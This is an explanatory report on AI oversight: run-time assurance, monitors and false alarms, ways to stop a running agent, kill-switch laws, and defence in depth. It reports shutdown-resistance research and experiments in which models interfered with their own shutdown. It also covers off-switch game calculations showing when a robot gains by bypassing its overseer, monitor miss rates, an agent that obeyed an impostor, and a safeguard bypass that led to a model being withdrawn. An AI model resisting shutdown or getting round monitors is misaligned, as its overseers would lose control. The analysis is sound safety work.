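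A model can abstain often without abstaining in the right cases. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares eight recent models on questions that include the correct answer and on the same questions with a wrong answer in its place. When the correct answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0 percent to 63 percent, with ChatGPT Astra the highest. Removing the correct answer raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The models thus differed mostly in how cautious they were in general.

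Training can teach a model when to fall back. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between 0 and 1 for a fallback such as "I don't know". An attempt then has a higher expected reward than a fallback only if its chance of success is above c. Ordinary training gives no reward for a fallback, so guessing is the better choice even when the chance of success is only 1 percent.

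This simple reward was unstable. In a maze where a small model could head for the goal or for an easily reached safe square, standard training drove the fallback rate towards zero when c was 0.1, but the model always went to the safe square when c was 0.3 or above. A model that always falls back almost never reaches the goal, so it gets almost no signal that the goal is worth more. Arora and colleagues therefore maximize (1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E), where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error. Because log p_S falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task.

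On problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1 percent to 8.9 percent, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but at least a third of the answers the model gave were still wrong, so anyone relying on them would have to check them. The error rate is a share of all problems, including those the model declined. Success was at most 20.9 percent to begin with and so at most 17.8 percent afterwards, which means the model answered at most 26.7 percent of the problems.

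### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance is a method from control engineering in which a separate mechanism checks a system's commands as it runs and replaces the unsafe ones. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally operates the system and does not have to be proven safe. A backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and they also verify the rule for switching between the two.

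Suppose a driverless car is approaching a stationary lorry. The engineers first define the admissible states, which are those that satisfy every safety limit. Here, they are the states in which the distance d to the lorry is above zero. But a car in an admissible state can still be certain to crash, for example if it is half a metre from the lorry and travelling at full speed.

The next step is to work out the recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system recoverable. If the simple controller only brakes, with deceleration a, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is recoverable when the available distance d is at least that long. At 30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 150 metres.

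The switching rule then needs a margin. Suppose it checks the car every tenth of a second, and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel 3 metres and speed up enough to need 152 metres to stop. The rule must therefore switch control to the brakes at about 155 metres. Until then, it places no restrictions on the advanced controller.

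This design is appealing because the proof covers only the brakes, the rule and the physics. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. The fallback can also be much less capable than the advanced controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

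The proof holds only if its physical assumptions are correct. If rain cuts the available deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 450 metres to stop, so switching at 155 metres would be far too late.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a human, a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in an F-16 fighter. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would follow and takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain.

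### Fallbacks for a general agent

The paying agent has no fallback equivalent to the car's brakes. Distance and speed are enough to work out where the car can stop. A company's affairs include contracts, bank balances and what a supplier concluded from yesterday's email, and no equation predicts how an action will change them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers can't list an agent's possible failures in advance, and that some established run-time methods need a model of the environment that agents don't have. Engineers can easily verify a program that refuses every further action, but they can't show that refusing always leads to a safe state, because the agent may be halfway through a task.

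Sah and Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, added run-time checks to agents handling simulated airline and retail customers. The checks intercepted up to 94 percent of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents successfully completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. Both models were fairly small, so stronger ones may recover better from a blocked action.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its agent writes a plan, and a program verifies the plan against formal rules before the agent uses any tool. If a check later blocks an action, the verified plan guides the agent towards a permitted alternative. The paper reports no rule violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best competing methods. But the guarantee applies only to rules someone has written, so a forged invoice would still get through if no rule covered changed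 account numbers.

Where no verified fallback exists, designers can aim for graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance or powers in steps rather than all at once. In Dymond's example, a drone that can't identify the type of land beneath a flood may still report that the area is flooded. For agents, Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope" with three settings: the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. The paying agent might normally pay invoices itself, switch to drafting payments for approval when something looks odd, and then be restricted further to only reading records.

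The system could also switch to a weaker model, which may be less able to carry out an elaborate harmful plan. But a weaker model may also make more ordinary mistakes, and it could accept the same forged invoice if it learned from similar data. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a fallback doesn't need verification in advance if the system checks its commands at run time. The method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Those checks work because engineers can predict an aircraft's path, so similar checks for a company would again require predicting its affairs.

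Read-only access is more promising, because the bank and the database can enforce it without relying on the agent. It stops wrong payments, but an agent that can still send email could leak the records it reads. It also stops the agent from paying bills, so the company must notice that they are going unpaid. There is little direct evidence on how well either substitute works. Arora and colleagues mention handing the task to another model and restoring a database as possible fallbacks, but their experiments used mazes, maths problems and the game Minesweeper.

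The remaining option is to hand control to a person, which depends first on whether they have enough time to act. In cars at SAE Level 3, one level below the driverless car, the driver can stop paying attention but must take over on request. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the road and act, a car at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres, the full stopping distance in the earlier example. The F-16 pilot couldn't take over at all, and ten seconds was nearly too long. Auto GCAS reverses the usual arrangement and leaves control with the pilot until almost the last moment. Its designers measured when test pilots felt they had to pull up from a dive, and concluded that the system should wait until about 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. The paying agent is much better suited to human takeover, because most invoices can wait a day.

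But a person with plenty of time may still not pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced a routine request with a dangerous command partway through a session. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, and about 5 percent when they had already seen 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89 percent. Anthropic sells the product that these results favour, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

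### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and 1 in 10,000 is a failure. A monitor catches 99 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the correct actions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 percent. The monitor is quite accurate, but correct actions outnumber failures so heavily that the small fraction it flags by mistake accounts for most of the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

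A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more failures. gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the two-stage classifier that screens Claude Code's actions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions, and the full system wrongly flagged 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. At the failure rate in the example, the full system would catch 83 of the 100 failures and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

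These rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, describes an experiment with 128 artificial scenarios in which the same feature missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked and blocked about 20 percent of acceptable actions. A company would need to measure the rates on its own agent's work.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that an action is a failure, an alarm is worth raising when p times the cost of a missed failure exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If a missed failure costs $10,000 and a false alarm takes up $5 of a reviewer's time, the threshold is about 1 in 2,000. In the example, the false alarms cost about $50,000 and the real ones save up to $990,000, so the monitor is worth having even though 99 percent of its alarms are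 false.

That calculation assumes the reviewer examines the last alarm as carefully as the first. At two minutes each, 10,098 alarms take 337 hours. If reviewers recognised only 13.6 percent of the real failures, as the testers did, they would stop about 13 of the 99. This is only a rough guide, because the testers were looking at ordinary permission requests rather than alarms. Pilots are even less patient with false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single false pull-up to make pilots switch Auto GCAS off, and so lose all its protection. Far more false alarms are acceptable from a lift's door sensor, because passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

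False alarms are also disruptive in a fail-closed design, where the monitor blocks every flagged action until somebody releases it. In a task of 50 correct actions, a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99^50). At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. A designer can reduce the disruption by blocking only flagged actions that are hard to undo, such as payments to new accounts, and recording the others for later review.

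The monitor can fail too, so the designer has to decide what happens when it does. Auto GCAS fails open, meaning it doesn't take over if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is because faulty navigation data might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, and because there is normally a pilot at the controls. The paying agent's payments should stop when its monitor fails, because nobody else is checking the transfers and most of them can wait.

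## Stopping an AI system that is already running

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, the controls bring it to rest and then cut the power. In category 2, they bring it to rest and leave the power on. Category 0 may suit a small saw. A robot arm holding a car door above a worker probably needs category 1, so that it can put the door down before it loses power. Category 2 makes restarting easy, but a fault in the controls could set the arm moving again.

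The company whose agent makes payments has similar choices. It can kill the program in the middle of a payment, let it finish the payment and then withdraw its access to the bank, or pause it and leave its access in place. But the agent is harder to stop than the robot arm because several firms control different parts of it.

### Four kinds of stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes simple, sequenced, networked and distributed stops. The red button beside an escalator is a simple stop. Anyone nearby can see the danger, and pressing the button rarely makes things worse. People may still not press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then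 ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

Trained staff and automatic equipment must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because the plant holds hot or reactive material under pressure and an abrupt halt can release it. Attackers can target the safety equipment too. In 2017, investigators found malware written to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

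Railways need to coordinate stops across the network, because a train that halts on the line blocks the train behind it. On current British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations sends a message to the driver, who can continue to the next platform. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that their message had been received.

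Perez describes a distributed stop for AI agents. The model, the program that runs it, the tools and the accounts may belong to different firms, and halting one part can leave the others running. Unlike an escalator or a train, an agent may also find a way around the stop.

### What the company can cut

Suppose the paying agent starts sending money to a forger at 2 p.m. The company rents the model from an AI developer and runs the agent's program on a cloud provider's server. The model only produces output, such as a request to pay invoice 4127. The program reads that request and carries it out using the company's bank credentials (its passwords and digital keys). The program is conventional software, so, as Perez points out, revoking a credential or closing a connection stops it, whatever the model produces.

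| What somebody cuts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The program that carries out the model's requests | Payments waiting at the bank, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
| Its credentials | New payments from that account | Access through other credentials, and sessions the bank has already opened |
| One of its tools | One route to the bank | The program may try again or use another tool |
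| Its network connection | New contact with the bank and the model | Work on the server itself, and orders that have already left it |
| The chips that run the model | The model, for every customer who depends on those chips | The program, with any requests it has already received |

The company can itself stop the process, revoke the credentials, disable the tools and cut the network connection, sometimes with the cloud provider's help. It has no access to the chips. Someone could also cut the electricity, but that may destroy logs that investigators would need.

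None of these cuts undoes what the agent has already done. Suppose that by 2:10 p.m. it has made 12 payments, scheduled 30 more at the bank for midnight, and emailed eight suppliers with false information. If the company only kills the process, the 30 payments still go out. It would do better to revoke the credentials first, which prevents new payments, and then ask the bank to cancel the 30. After that it can save the logs, stop the process and write to the eight suppliers. This is close to a category 1 stop, but the order of steps is less obvious than for a robot arm, so someone needs to work it out before an emergency.

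Stopping a system can also create a new hazard. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a crude oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. He applied too few handbrakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply them with air. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The half-copied supplier table described earlier is a similar hazard on a much smaller scale, because the payment run still starts at midnight after the agent has stopped.

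### Off buttons and keep-alive signals

An off button works only if somebody notices the problem, decides to act and gets the command through. A keep-alive signal makes stopping the default. For example, an agent's bank access might expire unless a separate program renews it every five minutes. If the network fails, or the person who should press the button is asleep, the agent still loses its access. Railways used the same idea in the nineteenth century. Guards placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn approaching drivers, and an 1898 rule book told drivers who heard an explosion to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

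Shortening the interval between renewals reduces how long the agent can keep acting after the last one, but causes more accidental stops. If the agent makes a payment every ten seconds, up to 30 more can go out after the last five-minute renewal. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 fails for some harmless reason, such as a lost network message. Renewing every five minutes takes about 105,000 renewals a year, so the company can expect about one accidental stop. Renewing every five seconds takes about 6.3 million, so it can expect about 63 accidental stops. The company could let the agent miss a few renewals before it loses access, but a deliberate stop would then take longer.

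Automatic renewal would still let forged invoices through, so the company might make each renewal depend on a monitor's check of the latest payments. It should also keep the off button, because someone who notices a problem can use it to stop the system within seconds.

Several researchers have proposed building a similar signal into the chips that run large models. The chips would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorization. Perez notes that how well this works would depend on who decides whether to renew and what evidence they have. No AI law that Perez surveyed covers the chips.

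### Why a system might not accept a stop

Attempts to stop an AI system can fail for mundane reasons. Many companies run software that restarts any program that crashes, and that software can't distinguish a crashed agent from one that was deliberately stopped. A more worrying reason is that an agent can't finish its task if it is no longer running, so continuing to run is useful for almost any task.

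Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to let a human switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot moves first. It can bypass the human by acting at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so.

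Suppose an action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −20 with a probability of 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch in the human's hands. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting becomes

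0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only when e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If the human is wrong more often than that, they block so many good actions and allow so many bad ones that the robot does better by acting alone.

Whether the robot does better to act or to wait for the human depends on the robot's confidence as well as the human's judgment. If the action is good with a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. If the robot is certain, any error rate above zero makes acting better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that a robot has less incentive to allow a switch-off when it is too certain and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch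 problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a human of limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The overconfidence that makes a model a poor judge of its own X-ray labels therefore also gives it less reason to let a human switch it off.

Real people make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose a human blocks 3 percent of good actions and misses 86.4 percent of bad ones, in line with Anthropic's figures for the users and paid testers of its coding agent. Waiting is then worth 0.97 × 9 − 0.864 × 2, or about 7.0, the same as acting alone. These rates come from different groups and are only illustrative, but they suggest that even a well-designed robot has little reason to wait for an inattentive overseer.

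The game also assumes that the robot's objective is to benefit the human. If training has given an agent some other objective, its uncertainty about what would benefit the human is no reason for it to wait.

Repeated interruptions can change a system's behavior in unwanted ways even if it doesn't reason about switches. Perez recounts a 2016 result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them. For example, if an operator pauses a warehouse robot whenever it drives past the loading bay, and the robot earns no reward while it waits, it may learn to avoid the bay or the operator. Developers can make only some learning algorithms "safely interruptible", meaning that interruptions don't distort what the system learns to do.

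Elliott Thornley later proved three theorems showing that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. For example, suppose an agent values finishing its work at 100 and being shut down at 40, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will shut it down. Disabling the button raises its expected value by 0.2 × 60, or 12, so the agent will give up anything worth less than 12 to disable it. If it valued shutdown more than the work, it would have a similar reason to get someone to press the button. According to Perez, the theorems reveal a trade-off, because properties that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, can strengthen this incentive.

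Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), want an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that otherwise works effectively. They prove that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. A task worth 1,001 outweighs a penalty of 1,000 for disobedience, and a sufficiently valuable task outweighs any finite penalty. A designer therefore has to rank obedience above every task, much as a dictionary puts every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B. This ranking works only if the systems around the agent can cope when it shuts down, so the designer still needs a safe state.

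Vincent Conitzer has proposed an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to achieve this, it does useful work assigned to it as a secondary goal. Once it is capable enough to defeat its containment, it shuts itself down. Developers would then have to stop building stronger systems, but nothing in the design can make them do so.

In experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown in up to 97 percent of runs, while the rate was about 16 percent in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, as Perez reports. Nobody knows how often models do this in ordinary use.

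Agents can also obey too readily. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A stop mechanism therefore needs to check who is giving the order, and both the check and the enforcement of the order should work without the agent's cooperation. For the paying agent, the bank is well placed to check the order and enforce it.

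### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also examined real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding instructions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Fixed rules settled most of the models' disagreements, and Perez decided the cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

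In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident was still coded as having no stop.

The other 241 incidents included a stop. Companies made 76 of these stops voluntarily, government agencies ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers made another 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

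In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
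| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Legal authority was missing in 506 cases, or 80 percent. A typical example is COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew for years, but no institution existed to suspend it, and the courts that heard challenges didn't halt it. For physical harm and agents, by contrast, the technical means to stop the system was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study offers little evidence about systems like the paying agent.

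These proportions depend heavily on how the coding worked. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. After correcting for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so two models can make the same mistake.

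There is no agreement figure for the choice between "legal" and "technical", and one coding rule had a large effect on that choice. The rule classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, even though nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. If every informational case in the legal column moved to the technical column, the legal share would fall from 80 to 43 percent. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the headline result depends on the classification of one kind of harm.

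No incident was classified as "not feasible even in principle", but a stop counted as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology. A catalogue of harms also leaves out many successful stops, because systems halted in time rarely make the news. The 80 percent therefore applies only to reported harms, and the proportion for all AI failures may be much lower.

### Who may order a stop

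Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. One is the EU AI Act, which requires in Article 14(4)(e) that human overseers be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organisation using the system assigns the overseers. No public authority may order them to press the button. Under Article 26(5), the organisation must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but it largely has to judge this for itself, using the provider's instructions.

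European authorities have more power over what is on the market. National authorities can have a dangerous high-risk system withdrawn or recalled, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty to supply a stop button, so in December 2026 no provider has to supply one yet. The duty will not apply to the paying agent unless the list of high-risk uses changes.

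South Korea and Vietnam give public bodies a more direct power to stop AI systems. The head of any central government agency in Korea can order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient of the order must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated body supports it. In Vietnam, whose AI law took effect in March 2026, the authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

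No American law on AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would create that power. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would cover a system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million and the company behind it offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to be able to stop its model from processing requests, block accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down completely.

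The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order any of these measures after a "covered incident". Examples include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin with reduced access. The company would carry it out, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. A company that violated an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

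The bill may not cover the kind of system that prompted it. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, and Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that one of the models involved had not been released. A model that no outside customer can use yet might not meet the definition of a covered system. Perez identifies two other gaps. The listed measures don't cover the servers on which a customer runs an agent, and the bill doesn't specify the order in which a company should apply them. Congress had not passed the bill by early October 2026, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

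In the United Kingdom, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state order an emergency shutdown. The Cabinet Office opposed this "last-resort power" on 11 September (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). The government argued that blocking access to a model in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). It added that companies are responsible for making their products safe, and that it was considering more targeted measures for the most serious risks. The proposal remained before Parliament, but the refusal made a new law less likely, according to Arab 48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026).

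### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government had a widely used model switched off without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but it had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

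At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. It couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check their users' nationality.

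Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would essentially halt every new release in the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument. The government published neither the directive nor any specific finding, so outsiders can't tell whether its evidence justified the stop.

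Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. The government allowed access to return in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

This stop was technically easy because Anthropic controlled access to the model, but the cutoff was far broader than the order required. If the paying agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on a Friday evening, while any payments it had already scheduled at the bank would still have gone out. The company could have switched to another Anthropic model if somebody had tested the agent with it.

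Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose because they govern who can access a model, not how it behaves. They would have left a dangerous model available if only Americans used it. Aviation law is better suited. As Perez recounts, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 under an explicit emergency power, and it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after publishing the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

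### Objections to kill switches

One objection is that stopping a system may do more harm than letting it run. A hospital or water supplier that depends on an AI system may have nothing ready to replace it. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could require a company to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This helps only if the backup works and can carry the load. Otherwise, the hospital that had cut its radiologists' hours would still have almost 2,500 unread scans after ten days.

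Someone could also misuse the switch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason that the government was far more likely to misuse the bill or create new problems with it than to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and then stop competing on safety. An impostor or prankster could also trigger the switch. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in one year.

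Perez proposes several protections against misuse. The system should verify who is giving a command and whether they have the authority to give it. A government order should state its reasons, identify what has to stop, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Those affected should get a prompt review. As far as outsiders can tell, the Fable 5 directive lacked most of these protections. They do less to address Thierer's point about minimum standards. No such law is in force in the United States, so there is no direct evidence on whether he is right.

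The British government's argument about copies is the hardest to answer. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it, and the developer can't switch it off on their computers. Even a court order to delete a model depends largely on trust, because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy remains. In TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that switching off access to a model in an emergency would do little to protect a country from more powerful systems built in the United States. Arab 48 reports that he still considers a switch better than none, but he would rather see British politicians press the US government for rules that slow development.

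A switch is more useful against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as Fable 5 did. A national switch can also cut off a model in a data centre in that country. This wouldn't prevent misuse abroad, but it could end an incident at home if someone detects it in time. Critics cited by Arab 48 point out that some attacks by AI agents went unnoticed for months and were largely over by the time anyone found them.

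Even a switch that works may go unused, because the person who presses it often has to answer for the consequences. Suppose a clerk notices something odd about an AI agent's payments. Stopping the agent would cost $2,000 in late fees, and there is a 10 percent chance that it would prevent a $100,000 loss to fraud. The company should want the clerk to stop it, since the expected saving is $10,000. But nine times out of ten there is no fraud, and the clerk has to explain the late fees. Pilots face similar pressure. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, they are supposed to abandon the landing and try again, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time.

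Companies can make the decision to stop a system easier by setting the conditions for a stop in advance and making some stops automatic. They can also protect the people who stop it. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and the operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. The company whose agent makes payments could adopt a similar rule that lets any clerk suspend payments for an hour without having to justify a false alarm.

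## Combining safeguards that may fail together

A company whose clerk can suspend payments will also want other safeguards, such as a list of approved accounts, a daily cap and a monitor that checks each payment, because a forged invoice may arrive while the clerk is at lunch. Using several safeguards so that no single failure leads to harm is called defence in depth. Nuclear engineers, for example, make normal operation very reliable and also prepare surveillance and emergency plans in case it fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as a typical safety goal of this kind.

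The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. If two safeguards each fail in 1 percent of cases, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

How much protection defence in depth, the use of several safeguards together, provides depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten hypothetical safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If each fails exactly when the others do, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. Google DeepMind has appealed to defence in depth for preventing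 misuse of its models, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, so the independence of their safeguards matters a great deal.

### The cost of a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of n safeguards fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that defeats them all. The probability that all of them fail together is then about

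βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is 1 percent and β is 10 percent, the probability that two safeguards fail together is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. This is about eleven times the probability for independent safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure if 10% of failures share a cause |
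|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
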